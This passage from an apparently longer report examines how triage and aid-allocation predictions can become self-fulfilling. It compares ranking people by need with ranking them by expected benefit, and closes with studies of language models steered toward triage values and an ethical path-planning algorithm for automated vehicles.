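Suppose doctors believe hardly anyone survives a certain kind of hemorrhage. They withdraw life support early, nearly all the patients die, and the next doctor who looks at the records sees a mortality rate close to 100%. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes predictions that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. Some of these patients would have died a week later anyway, while others would have lived. The records look the same for both, so they can't show how many patients doctors could have saved.

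Becker and colleagues (2001), in *Withdrawal of support in intracerebral hemorrhage may lead to self-fulfilling prophecies*, studied 87 patients. Thirty died, 23 of them after doctors withdrew support. Even among the 27 patients with very large hemorrhages and deep unconsciousness, nine survived. When the researchers added withdrawal to their statistical model of who died, no other factor had any predictive value left. A model built on such records therefore partly predicts what doctors will decide. The result does not prove that withdrawal killed people who would have lived, since doctors withdraw support mostly from the sickest.

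In two studies of patients with brain hemorrhage or head injury, most deaths followed decisions to limit or withdraw life support. In *Early mortality following spontaneous intracerebral hemorrhage*, a review of 1,421 patients' charts, such decisions accounted for 68% of deaths. In *Clinical outcomes and end-of-life treatment in 596 patients*, a Dutch study of head injuries, about 71% of hospital deaths followed withdrawal of life support.

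One way to test the predictions is to treat everyone fully for a while and see who lives. Morgenstern, Zahuranec and colleagues (2015), in *Full medical support for intracerebral hemorrhage*, followed 109 patients with bleeding in the brain at five American hospitals. Their doctors planned not to withdraw treatment or write do-not-resuscitate orders for the first five days. Such an order tells staff not to restart a patient's heart, but in practice it often reduces other treatment too. A standard severity score predicted that 50% of the patients would die within 30 days, but only 20.2% did. After 90 days, 27.1% had died and 21.5% were bedridden and needed constant care, but 29.9% could at least walk without another person's help.

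The gap of 30 percentage points probably overstates the harm done by early limits on care. The study had no comparison group, and intensive care had improved since researchers devised the score. The hospitals also left out 148 patients with early do-not-resuscitate orders, who were older and more deeply unconscious than the patients in the study. The score accounts for some of that difference, but perhaps not all.

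Sanders and colleagues (2024), in *Recovery Potential in Patients Who Died After Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Treatment*, used matching instead. They studied 90 people with traumatic brain injuries who had died after treatment was withdrawn, and matched 80 of them with patients who had been about equally likely to have treatment withdrawn but whose doctors continued it. Of the 56 matched patients the researchers could follow for six months, 31 died. More than 30% of the survivors regained at least partial independence. Matching cannot account for what doctors saw at the bedside but nobody recorded, and some of the most severely injured patients had no match.

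More than 30% of the withdrawals in that study took place within three days of the injury. The Neurocritical Care Society recommends waiting at least 72 hours, according to the research review *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments*. Recovery can take far longer. UPMC's *Timing of Recovery After Severe Traumatic Brain Injury* (2026) describes a study at the Pittsburgh hospital in which more than a third of patients who were fully dependent after three months had regained at least partial independence by two years.

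Pessimism can also affect patients whom nobody has given up on. Hemphill (2007), in *Do-not-resuscitate orders, unintended consequences, and the ripple effect*, discusses 8,233 hemorrhage patients at 234 California hospitals. The more often a hospital used do-not-resuscitate orders in the first 24 hours, the higher an individual patient's odds of death, even after adjustment for many patient and hospital characteristics. Hospitals that used these orders most also performed less brain surgery and put fewer patients on ventilators. Hemphill thinks frequent early orders are a sign that the staff expect little from treatment and provide less of it to everyone with the condition, not that one patient's order harms another.

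Other studies suggest that doctors' predictions are often right. In *Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Therapy in Patients With Intracranial Hemorrhage*, Weimer, Nowacki and Frontera (2016) built a model from patients who had received full treatment and applied it to 26 who had died after withdrawal. The model predicted that, with continued treatment, the typical patient would have had a 35% chance of dying in the hospital but a 98% chance of being dead or severely disabled a year later. Doctors who aimed to prevent survival with severe disability had therefore judged these patients fairly well. But a triage scheme that counted only survival to discharge would class most of them as savable.

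How long doctors observe a patient also matters. In *Prognostic value of 'late' electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation*, doctors combined several tests and in most cases waited at least seven days after a cardiac arrest before withdrawing support. Some patients stayed on treatment despite poor results, and none of them recovered unexpectedly. The case against early predictions is therefore much stronger than the case against predicting at all. This is a problem for triage, because a rescuer has only seconds to decide.

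### A model that stays accurate while it does harm

After hospitals start using a prediction model, they often test whether it still ranks patients correctly. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025), van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues prove that a model can pass this test because it has harmed people.

One example is a hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer people because of the side effects. It builds a model to predict who will be alive in six months. Patients with fast-growing tumors tend to die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But these were the patients the treatment helped most, because fast-growing tumors respond better to radiation.

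Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, and radiotherapy does nothing for slow-growing tumors but raises six-month survival from 30% to 50% for fast-growing ones:

| Policy | Survivors with slow-growing tumors | Survivors with fast-growing tumors | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 70 | 50 | 0.60 |
| Treat only slow-growing tumors | 70 | 30 | 0.70 |

For a model that sorts patients into two groups, the area under the curve is the average of the share of survivors who were in the group with the better prognosis and the share of deaths that occurred in the group with the worse prognosis. Under the old policy these shares were 70/120 and 50/80, which average 0.60. Under the new policy both are 70/100, so the average rises to 0.70 and the model appears to have improved, even though twenty more people die.

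The general result applies when the hospital used to treat either everyone or nobody and now treats only patients with a good prognosis. If treatment never does harm, the area under the curve cannot fall. A rise means that patients with a poor prognosis are doing worse if the hospital used to treat everyone, or that those with a good prognosis are doing better if it used to treat nobody, so the area alone doesn't show whether the new policy has helped or harmed patients.

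A calibration check would reveal the change at first, because the model predicted 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumors and only 30% now survive. But staff might conclude that the model was too optimistic and retrain it on the new data. It would then predict 30%, which would be accurate for as long as the hospital withheld treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital adopts it, it has not changed outcomes, because either nobody's treatment changed or it changed only for people whom treatment did not affect.

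The proofs cover a simple case, with two groups of patients and an earlier policy that treated them all the same way. Triage also differs from the radiotherapy example, in which nobody gains when the hospital stops treating fast-growing tumors. An hour of surgery that a triage team withholds from one person can save another. A triage rule could therefore produce the same rise in the area under the curve and still save lives overall. To find out, officials would have to count deaths among everyone affected. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomized trials in which only some caregivers use the model. They also recommend models that predict the effect of treatment.

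A model that learns from its own decisions could make the problem worse. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions have influenced. That would keep the model from counting deaths after treatment was withheld as new evidence for its predictions, but it still wouldn't show what treatment could have done. Cases in which doctors treated patients despite a prediction of a poor outcome are more useful, because they show whether the prediction was right.

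### Outcomes that nobody sees

Acting on a prediction that help won't work removes the chance to check it, even when the prediction causes no deaths. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, studied 2,391 people who were unconscious after a cardiac arrest. For 1,431 of them, nobody could tell what full treatment would have achieved. Most of these had died after doctors withdrew life support, and the others died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest, sometimes perhaps after doctors had held back further treatment. The potential recovery rate for the whole group was therefore somewhere between 26%, if none of the 1,431 could have recovered, and 86%, if all of them could have.

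The researchers tried to narrow this range by asking 38 experts to review the cases, with three or four assigned to each. In 63.8% of the cases, at least one expert thought the patient had had at least a 1% chance of waking up and leaving the hospital alive. In only 15.9% did all the assigned experts think so. With a threshold of 10%, the shares fall to 14.2% and about 1.3%. Most of these patients therefore probably had poor prospects, and a patient with a 1% chance would rarely get a bed in a disaster. But the experts knew that the patients had died, and they had learned to judge such cases in hospitals where doctors often withdraw support, so their estimates may reflect the same pessimism the review was meant to detect.

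A fixed rule can also hide improvements in treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. The hospital's model predicts a lower chance than that for people who have had a stem-cell transplant. If better machines later raised their chances to 30%, the hospital would not find out, because none of these patients would be on the machine.

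### Learning from the first 20 patients

Failing to find out how well help works can lose more lives than a mistaken choice. In one version of the earlier 1,000 choices between patients like A and B, the estimates for A share one error, so A's gain is equally likely to be 0.1 every time or 0.9 every time. Suppose a single rescue service makes these choices one after another and can learn from the early results. It could always choose B, always choose A, or choose A in the first 20 cases and then continue with whichever choice saves more people.

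| Policy | Lives saved if A's gain is 0.1 | Lives saved if A's gain is 0.9 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always treat B | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Always treat A | 100 | 900 | 500 |
| Treat A 20 times, then follow the result | 394 | 900 | 647 |

If A's gain is 0.1, the trial saves two people instead of the eight that treating B would have saved, and the service then switches to B and saves 392 more. If the gain is 0.9, treating A during the trial was already the better choice, and the service continues to treat A. A service that knew A's gain from the start would save 650 people on average, only three more than a service that has to run the trial.

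Twenty cases are enough here because the two possible gains from treatment are so far apart. A's chance of survival without help is at most 0.1, so about two to four of the 20 would live with treatment if the gain is small, and at least about 18 if it is large. If the possible gains were 0.3 and 0.7, and A always died without treatment, a trial of 20 cases would lead to the wrong choice about 3% of the time. The trial would still save about 544 people on average, compared with 500 for always treating A.

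A heavy confidence discount prevents this kind of learning. A service that puts B first because A's range is wide will treat B 1,000 times and learn nothing about treating A, so the discount helps preserve the doubt that justified it. A service that maximizes expected value starts with A and switches to B if the first few patients die, so it learns about A without planning to.

Maximising expected value one choice at a time does not always save the most people. Suppose there is a one in four chance that A's gain is 0.9, and otherwise it is 0.1. The best estimate is then 0.3, so a service that looks at one choice at a time always treats B and saves 400 people. Treating A the first 20 times, then choosing whichever option the results favour, would save about 520. The trial saves two fewer people on average than treating B would, but the service can expect to make up the difference over the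 next 16 patients. Formal rules for scheduling such trials all have to balance that early loss against the later benefit.

### What the calculation leaves out

The arithmetic depends on one unknown fact applying to every patient like A. If their gains varied independently instead, the service would learn little from 20 cases beyond the average of 0.5 it already expected. The arithmetic also depends on the service seeing each result before it makes the next choice. Survival after surgery may be clear within days, but recovery from a brain injury can take two years. A single town may never have 20 people with the same crush injury, so several services would have to pool their records.

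Treating A also does not always provide new information. In one version of the case from the previous sections, A's chance of survival is known to be 0.95 with treatment but could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.85 without it. Rescuers would learn nothing new by treating such patients, but they could learn more by recording how many survive untreated. Records of people who were set aside can therefore show how much danger they were in, but not what treatment would have achieved.

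Most importantly, the totals allow lives saved later to offset the harm to the 20 people who wait during the trial. If A's gain turns out to be 0.1, about six more people will have died than if the service had treated B. The people who wait gain nothing from the knowledge, and nobody at a collapsed building can ask them to agree to the trial. Their complaint is weaker when A has the higher best estimate, because the available evidence then gave A the stronger claim to treatment. It is much stronger when the estimate for A is 0.3, because the service would then be passing over a patient it expected to help more, for the sake of people who are not yet hurt.

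A service can often learn without passing over anyone. Hospitals can give full treatment to patients with poor prospects when beds are free, as the five hospitals in Morgenstern and colleagues' study did, and rescue teams can treat expectant patients once the others are safe. The results would come from better conditions than a disaster, and patients who waited may have deteriorated. Even so, the results would narrow the range of estimates for people like A, with little or no harm to people like B.

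### What to build before the next disaster

In triage, a low chance of preventing harm is a reason to put someone last, but car engineers treat it as a reason for stricter safeguards. The international standard ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, covers hazards caused by faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazard by the severity of the possible injuries, by exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the fault could hurt someone) and by controllability. Perforce's *What Is ISO 26262?* explains that controllability measures how likely the driver's actions or some outside measure are to prevent harm once the hazard occurs. It runs from C0, for hazards that are controllable in general, to C3, for those that are difficult or impossible to control.

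Together the ratings determine a safety level from A to D, with D requiring the strictest safeguards. "QM" means that ordinary quality management is enough. Jama Software's *What Is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL)?* gives the standard's full grid, which includes these levels for the most severe injuries:

| Exposure | C1: simple to control | C2: most drivers can control it | C3: difficult or impossible to control |
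|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | QM | QM | A |
| Low | QM | A | B |
| Medium | A | B | C |
| High | B | C | D |

A fault that could kill someone in everyday driving is level B if nearly any driver could recover from it, and level D if hardly any could. According to EE World's *What are ASILs and how do they work*, hazards always count as C3, the least controllable class, when there is no human driver, so the chance that someone might grab the wheel can't lower a self-driving car's rating.

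The two practices are consistent because they involve different decisions. A triage team has to divide the surgeons and ambulances it has at that moment, so time spent on someone it can't save is taken from someone it can. Car engineers decide what to build long before any crash. They can add a second sensor or redesign the brakes, so a driver's lack of control does not limit what they can do.

Low controllability is closer to high danger than to a small added chance of survival. Suppose a fault would occur 1,000 times over the life of a car model, and a safeguard would prevent it every time. The safeguard would prevent 10 injuries if drivers could otherwise avoid harm in 99% of cases, but 900 if they could avoid it in only 10%. Engineers give priority to the less controllable hazard because their work makes more difference there, which is the same reason a triage team gives for treating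 B before the person with the crushing head injury.

Planners may wrongly apply the triage team's judgment to decisions about what to build. The fifth casualty at the collapsed building had a 0.7 chance of survival with a neurosurgeon within the hour and 0.1 without one, and was classed as expectant only because no surgeon was within reach. If a region had ten such casualties a year, about nine would die. A planner who took "expectant" to describe the injury would think those nine deaths unavoidable, when all ten casualties had lacked fast transport and a helicopter could have saved about six more of them. Triage records would therefore be more useful if they stated what was missing as well as the category.

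The evidence that pessimism holds back investment is indirect. Morgenstern and colleagues write that doctors had developed a "nihilistic attitude" because brain hemorrhage had no specific treatment and trials of drugs and surgery had failed. Better organization seems to have helped anyway. In *Are do-not-resuscitate orders associated with limitations of care beyond their intended purpose*, Minhas, Sammut-Powell and colleagues (2021) report that survival improved markedly after an English hospital introduced a standard set of early treatments for hemorrhage, and that a fall in early do-not-resuscitate orders statistically accounted for the improvement. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the hospital may have contributed.

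Planners also have limited budgets, so they can't fund every safeguard that might help someone with poor prospects. But they have more options than a rescue team, and the best one may be to act before anyone is hurt. Surgery would raise the survival chance of the person with the crushing head injury by only 0.04, but a stronger building might have prevented the injury altogether.

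## How do AI systems that allocate help rank people today?

Most systems that allocate help rank people by danger or need, which they can predict from past records. Fewer rank people by how much the help would change their outcome. The two rankings often favor different people, and in one large trial, ranking by need did worse than choosing at random. Almost none of these systems show how well supported each estimate is.

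The best evidence comes from studies of cash payments, reminders and phone calls, because researchers can withhold them from some people and compare the results. In these studies, "need" means how badly a person will fare without help, which corresponds to danger in triage. "Benefit" means how much the help improves the person's outcome (the treatment effect), which corresponds to the added chance of survival.

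### When the neediest people gain less

Programs that give cash to poor households often use a proxy means test. In this test, as described in *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026), officials predict each household's consumption from observable characteristics and pay households whose predicted consumption falls below a threshold. The test does not estimate what the money would do for each household.

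Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022), in *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, compared households' need for aid with how much they benefited from it in rural western Kenya. The charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000, three-quarters of what an average household spent in a year, to households with thatched roofs in randomly chosen villages. Between 9 and 31 months after payments were due to start, surveyors interviewed households in those villages and in villages that received nothing.

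The researchers used 16 facts recorded beforehand about each of 4,749 households, such as household size, major possessions and employment, to predict how the household would fare without the cash and how much the cash would change that. They then compared the neediest half with the half with the largest predicted gains, though a household could belong to both.

| Outcome | Level without cash in the neediest half, compared with average | Level without cash in the half with the largest gains, compared with average | Extra gain from choosing by benefit instead of need, as a share of the average gain |
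|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption per person | 31% lower | 25% higher | 51% |
| Assets per person | 75% lower | 58% higher | 19% |
| Income per person | 43% lower | 9% higher | 18% |

The gains in the last column are for whole households. Household size was the best predictor of both need and gains. Larger households were better off per person without the cash and also gained more from it, perhaps because they could spare an adult for riskier but better-paid work. Households headed by middle-aged adults tended to gain most, while those headed by young or old people tended to be neediest. Switching between ranking by need and ranking by gains would therefore also move money between age groups.

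The better ranking depends partly on how much more an extra dollar is worth to a poorer household. Haushofer and colleagues found that, under the usual range of assumptions about this, an official would choose at least as many households from those with the largest gains as from the neediest. In the published version, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025) conclude that ranking by need alone is unattractive unless the official's preferences are "extremely redistributive".

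The argument that a dollar matters more to the poor has no direct equivalent for survival. If each life counts equally, raising someone's chance of survival by 0.1 is worth the same whether they start at 0.1 or at 0.8. The case for helping the most endangered casualty first therefore has to rest on fairness.

The Kenyan result is also limited to households poor enough to qualify for the program, and it did not hold on an index of food security, where the neediest gained more. Haushofer and colleagues discount that exception because the index measures something closer to food per person, and a fixed payment buys less per person in a large household. They also suggest that giving one program to the people who gain most may strengthen the case for giving another to the neediest.

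Ranking people by benefit works best when those who gain most on one outcome also gain most on others. This was largely true in Kenya, where predicted gains in consumption, assets and income had correlations of 0.65 to 0.79 with one another. *Cash versus Kind* (2021), which compares cash with a child nutrition program in Rwanda, found little correlation across outcomes in who would do better with which kind of help. Careful targeting could therefore improve a single outcome but offered only modest gains in overall welfare. A triage system could face the same problem if the patients most likely to be saved by treatment were not those most likely to gain independence from it.

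### People who need only a push

A system that ranks people by need can give them help that barely affects them. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) studied text and email reminders to renew applications for federal student aid. In 2017, the City University of New York and the research organization ideas42 sent the reminders to a random half of 25,167 community college students. The reminders raised the share who applied by a priority deadline from about 37% to 43%.

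Athey and colleagues used these results to estimate what would have happened under different ways of choosing students if the university could remind only half of them.

| Students who get reminders | Share of the gain from reminding everyone |
|---|---|
| The half least likely to apply without a reminder | Less than a third |
| A random half | 50% |
| The half with the largest gains, as estimated by a causal forest | 68% |
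| The half with the largest gains, as estimated by a simpler model | About 75% |

A causal forest is a large set of decision trees that divide people into groups whose responses to treatment differ as much as possible. It estimates how much a student would gain from reminders by comparing similar students who got them with those who did not.

The simpler model first predicts each student's chance of applying without a reminder, then assumes that a reminder multiplies everyone's odds of applying by the same factor. If that factor is 1.35, a student with a 50% chance would gain about 7 percentage points, while a student with a 5% or 95% chance would gain less than 2. Students in the middle gain most because a small push can change what they do.

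Choosing the students most likely to apply also worked well, but the university could not have known this without an experiment. Students who had dropped out of college responded less to reminders, which helps explain why choosing the students least likely to apply did so badly.

The trial shows that a ranking can go badly wrong when it assumes that the people with the most room to improve will improve most. But casualties with middling chances may not always gain most, because a reminder is a weak treatment, while surgery can turn near-certain death into likely survival.

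Doctors face a similar choice when they decide whose blood pressure to treat intensively. *The High-benefit Approach* describes the usual practice as a high-risk approach, which selects people with a systolic pressure of at least 130. The Systolic Blood Pressure Intervention Trial (SPRINT) found that intensive treatment reduced the risk of cardiovascular disease by 25% compared with standard treatment. According to *Machine learning in hypertension*, Inoue and colleagues applied a causal forest to data from SPRINT and a second trial to identify the patients who would benefit most.

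Under the high-benefit approach, a patient with a blood pressure of 128 could qualify if intensive treatment would help a great deal, while one with a blood pressure of 145 might not. The original SPRINT analysis found no significant differences in benefit between demographic groups. A later analysis found that among Black participants, the benefit varied with whether they lived alone. Researchers who search a finished trial for such combinations of traits can find some by chance, so a hospital would need evidence from new patients before relying on them.

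*Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* reports early evidence from routine care, in outreach to people covered by Medicaid, the American public insurance program for people with low incomes. Patients had meaningfully fewer acute care visits when care managers chose whom to contact by predicted benefit instead of predicted risk. Care managers reached similar shares of patients under both approaches, so the difference probably did not come from choosing people who were easier to contact.

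The benefit ranking tended to favor people with a new diagnosis, a new medication or a refused insurance claim, while the risk ranking favored people with several established conditions who already used hospitals heavily. This was a cohort study, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the result. It is still one of the closest available comparisons to the choice a hospital would face.

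### Choosing whom to call each week

The Indian nonprofit ARMMAN sends automated health messages by phone to pregnant women and new mothers, many of whom stop listening. Its staff can call only about 2 to 4% of the women each week to encourage them to continue, according to *Limited Resource Allocation in a Non-Markovian World* (2023).

ARMMAN's partners built software that treats the choice of whom to call as a restless multi-armed bandit, a mathematical problem named after slot machines. Each woman is an "arm" that staff can pull by calling her. The arms are "restless" because a woman may start or stop listening even if nobody calls. The software uses her social and demographic details and earlier women's behavior to estimate how likely she is to start or stop, with and without a call.

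Suppose two women have stopped listening. The first has a 0.1 chance of starting again next week without a call and a 0.2 chance with one. The second has a 0.3 chance without a call and a 0.7 chance with one. The first woman is in greater need, but a call would raise her chance by only 0.1, compared with 0.4 for the second. The software gives each woman a score called a Whittle index, which is roughly the value of calling her now rather than not calling, including effects in later weeks. Staff call the women with the highest scores.

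*Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) describes a test that began in April 2021 and followed three groups of women for seven weeks. The groups totaled 23,003 women, according to *Decisions and Deployment* (2026), a review of the project. Staff called no one in the first group, called women in the second in the order they had enrolled, and called women selected by software in the third. They made about 225 calls a week in each of the last two groups, without knowing which group a woman was in.

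Calling the women the software chose prevented 622 drops in engagement compared with making no calls. That is about four for every ten calls if staff made calls in all seven weeks. The total adds up weekly drops, so a woman who stayed away for several weeks could count more than once. *Decision-Focused Evaluation* (2023) puts the reduction at about 30%.

The order of calls mattered a great deal. *Limited Resource Allocation in a Non-Markovian World* later compared policies using data on 2,252 women and found that calling them in rotation worked about as well as calling them at random. According to the paper, a rotation policy would cost as much as a better one and bring no benefit.

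An earlier design, described in *Selective Intervention Planning using Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021), combined need with benefit. A model trained on call records from more than 300,000 women first identified women likely to have low long-term engagement, and a bandit algorithm then chose which of them to call. This resembles a triage scheme that first identifies the people in danger and then selects those whom treatment would help. Need and benefit can still conflict, because the women most likely to drop out may also respond least to a call. Reaching them was still an open problem for ARMMAN in 2023.

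The field trial measured whether women listened to messages. Listening may improve their health, but the trial did not show that it did. Researchers can see within weeks how women respond with and without a call, which is an advantage over most triage research. They used data from a January 2022 trial to train the software for another trial that May. But if the software rarely chose a particular kind of woman, the new data would contain little evidence about how such women respond to calls, which again creates the problem of self-fulfilling predictions.

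### Why benefit is harder to estimate than danger

An agency can estimate the benefit of help only by comparing people who got it with people who did not. Chance errors in both groups affect that comparison, and benefit often varies less between people than danger does.

Suppose a trial includes 1,000 patients with one injury and 1,000 with another. Doctors treat half of each group, and about half of all the patients survive. The trial can measure the difference in danger between the two injuries to within about 6 percentage points, but the difference in benefit from treatment only to within about 9. If danger differs by 30 points and benefit by 5, the trial will easily show which injury is more dangerous, but it may well point to the wrong group as benefiting more.

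The student aid trial had this problem even with tens of thousands of participants. Athey and colleagues found that a one-point difference in students' predicted gains corresponded, on average, to a difference of only 0.55 to 0.79 points in their actual gains, depending on the year and the method. The causal forest could identify groups that responded more, but it exaggerated the differences between them.

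Their simpler model did better because it estimated in detail the chance that a student would apply without a reminder, which is easy to estimate, and used a single number for the gain from a reminder, which is hard to estimate. They also tested a model that added the causal forest's estimates to this approach and could give them less weight when they were noisy, much like the shrinkage described earlier. In simulations, the simpler model did well when gains varied little, especially with half as many students. The causal forest did better when gains varied a lot.

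The choice of method can also change which people appear to benefit. In the Kenyan data, Haushofer and colleagues found that the households chosen by ordinary regression were needier than those chosen by their preferred method but gained much less from the cash. The regression had greatly overestimated those households' gains, an example of the optimizer's curse. The people running a program would miss this error if they never checked its predictions against a comparison group.

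### Triage tools that predict urgent treatment

Software for sorting casualties usually doesn't predict how much danger people are in or how much treatment would help them. In *Triage in major incidents*, Xu, Malik and colleagues (2023) used records of 193,261 injured adults from England and Wales to train models to predict who would need urgent treatment. They counted patients as P1, the most urgent category, if doctors or ambulance crews had given them certain treatments soon after the injury, such as surgery to stop bleeding within four hours of reaching the hospital.

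The researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for expectant or dead, because their vital signs resembled those of P1 patients and might have made the models less accurate. The excluded patients made up less than 1% of the sample, so removing them barely affects the overall results, but the models never learned to tell which patients could be saved. A tool that only classes patients as P1 or not P1 would probably class many expectant patients as P1, and a senior clinician would have to decide later whether to set any of them aside.

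The researchers built 456 models that outperformed every existing tool they tested. They chose a short decision tree for the first sorting, based on whether the person is breathing, can obey commands and has a chest injury. For a more careful second sorting, they chose a model that runs on a phone or tablet and also takes as input whether the injury is blunt or penetrating.

| Tool | P1 patients it identifies | People it classes as P1 who are not | Area under the curve |
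|---|---|---|---|
| Battlefield Casualty Drills Triage Sieve, the existing tool with the highest sensitivity | 68.2% | 80.8% | 0.688 |
| New decision tree | 73.0% | 77.0% | 0.782 |
| New model for second sorting | 77.9% | 76.4% | 0.817 |

The third column shows the share of people classed as P1 who are false alarms. Among 1,000 patients like those in the test, about 97 would actually be P1. The decision tree would find about 70 of them and also flag roughly 235 other people. It does better than the existing tools, but a rescue team would still have far more "urgent" patients than it could treat at once, and the team could not use the tool to choose between them.

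Among 5,956 military patients, the second model identified 97.6% of the P1 patients. The military patients were mostly young men with blast or gunshot wounds, whereas more than half of the civilians had fallen from a low height. The researchers could not test the decision tree on the military records because too many lacked details about consciousness.

Defining urgency by treatment makes the models depend on what doctors chose to do. If surgeons seldom operated on a certain kind of patient, a model would rarely predict that such patients need surgery. Xu and colleagues found that being over 65 lowered the predicted chance of being P1, probably because so many older patients had only had minor falls. They warn that these patients poorly represent older people hurt in a major incident. Neither of the tools they chose uses age.

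### Language models with adjustable values

Some researchers want triage software to follow the values of the person using it. DARPA, the US military's research agency, runs a program called In the Moment for decisions where experts disagree and no single answer is right. *When Resources Are Limited and Stakes Are High* (2026) describes the software company Kitware's work on the program's first phase, which dealt with military triage when resources are scarce.

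Under an $11.5 million contract, Kitware built decision-making software from language models. The software rates each possible action on several "key decision-making attributes", such as fairness, then recommends one and explains why. A medic can question or overrule the recommendation. Kitware tested the software on patients generated by a physiology simulator. Kitware's account is partly promotional and includes no accuracy figures, but its researchers have published results on written cases.

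Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, introduced the Medical Triage Alignment dataset, a set of 62 triage scenarios. Cognitive scientists wrote them and labeled each answer as high or low on one or more of six attributes:

| Attribute | What a high level means | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol focus | Following the rules even when an exception might work better | 3 |
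| Fairness | Ignoring identity, group membership and past actions | 6 |
| Risk aversion | Preferring outcomes that vary less, even at some cost in expected value | 8 |
| Continuing care | Staying with a current patient instead of switching to a new one | 12 |
| Moral desert | Favoring people who behaved well or did not cause their own injury | 12 |
| Utilitarianism | Saving the most people, even if some with poor chances go untreated | 21 |

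Utilitarianism comes closest to the reasoning behind the expectant category. Risk aversion concerns how much outcomes vary, even when everyone knows the probabilities, so it differs from a confidence discount. In one scenario, a medic and an inexperienced colleague have six casualties. They can treat all six together, giving each a moderate chance, or they can split up, giving the medic's three a high chance and the colleague's three a low one. The dataset labels the second option as highly risk-averse.

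A numerical example can explain that label. Suppose the medic can either give six patients a 0.6 chance of survival each, or divide them, giving three a 0.9 chance and three a 0.3 chance. Both plans save 3.6 people on average. If the patients' outcomes are independent, dividing the patients lowers the standard deviation of the number of survivors from 1.2 to 0.95. This reduces the team's risk but puts three patients at much greater risk. The example assumes the probabilities are known.

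When Hu and colleagues told the model Llama 2 13B to be risk-averse, it chose to divide six patients rather than treat them together. The reason given in its output was that treating them together would probably lower overall survival, which the scenario does not state. When the researchers told it to value continuing care in another case, it kept an armed robber in the only available place in an ambulance, although the clerk the robber had shot was in equally serious condition.

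### How well the steering works

Researchers measure how well a model can be steered by asking it to favor a high level of an attribute and, separately, a low level. A model that ignores the instruction gives the same answer both times, so it scores 50% when only one answer fits each target. In 2024 results from Hu and colleagues, now mainly of historical interest, Llama 2 13B matched the target 83% of the time for high levels and 86% for low ones, while Falcon 7B did so less than 50% of the time for both.

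Llama 2 13B did best when researchers asked it five times to favor the target and five times to favor its opposite, then counted each answer for the opposite as a vote against that option. Asking five times for the target alone helped little.

*ALIGN* tested newer models on the same scenarios in 2025, with a single instruction and no voting:

| Model | Risk aversion | Fairness | Protocol focus | Utilitarianism | Average of all six attributes |
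|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 56.3% | 75.0% | 83.3% | 64.3% | 75.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.0% | 58.3% | 66.7% | 69.0% | 65.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 87.5% | 66.7% | 83.3% | 64.3% | 75.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.5% | 83.3% | 83.3% | 73.8% | 74.1% |
| Kaleido XXL | 87.5% | 50.0% | 100.0% | 83.3% | 82.6% |

Kaleido, a model built to judge whether an action supports a given value, had the best average score but did no better than an unsteered model on fairness. These differences are uncertain because the dataset is small. With eight scenarios and two targets each, 87.5% on risk aversion is 14 correct answers out of 16, and a perfect score on protocol focus is six out of six.

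In *DecisionFlow*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) corrected errors in the dataset and expanded it to 200 scenarios. Without steering, OpenAI's GPT-4o chose the answer showing a high level of the attribute being tested, such as fairness, in 85.5% of cases. An instruction to reason step by step toward a target level produced 87% accuracy for high targets but only 47% for low ones. The models therefore had a strong default that instructions only partly changed. This may be desirable when the target is low fairness, which can mean favoring friends or people of high status, but it is less helpful to a medic who has a good reason to depart from a protocol.

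DecisionFlow is designed to make the reasoning more explicit. A language model lists the possible actions and the facts relevant to each, gives the facts numerical weights, drops those with low weights, and adds up the rest to score each action. With this method, GPT-4o answered correctly 90.5% of the time for high targets and 68% for low ones, better than with the other methods tested.

A model can score its options and then recommend one that its scores don't support. In one of the errors Chen and colleagues describe, a model scored one plan 1.26 and another 1.17, then recommended the second. Human reviewers found that assigning weights and dropping facts was the least reliable step. A medic who saw only the final recommendation might not notice either kind of mistake.

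All these models are much less capable than the best ones available in December 2026, which may follow such instructions more reliably. Few published studies test how current models choose between casualties. The 2026 experiments by Yamin and colleagues, described in the first section, presented one patient at a time. A higher steering score would show only that a model follows the values someone gives it, not that those values, or the model's medical judgments, would save more people.

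### Sharing out the risk of a collision

An automated vehicle's choice of path affects how much danger each person faces. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, by Geisslinger and colleagues, describes an algorithm that calculates each person's risk by multiplying the probability of a collision by the harm it would probably cause. The algorithm then compares possible paths using the five principles listed in the first section.

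Suppose a car can pass close to a cyclist or move toward oncoming traffic, with these risks in arbitrary units:

| Path | Cyclist's risk | Passenger's risk | Total risk | Difference between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close to the cyclist | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Move toward oncoming traffic | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

Minimizing total risk favors passing close to the cyclist. Giving priority to the worst-off favors moving over, because that lowers the largest risk anyone faces from 3 to 2. Equal treatment also favors moving over, because both people then face the same risk. A maximum acceptable risk of 2.5 would rule out passing close. Responsibility could change the balance again if one of them had caused the dangerous situation.

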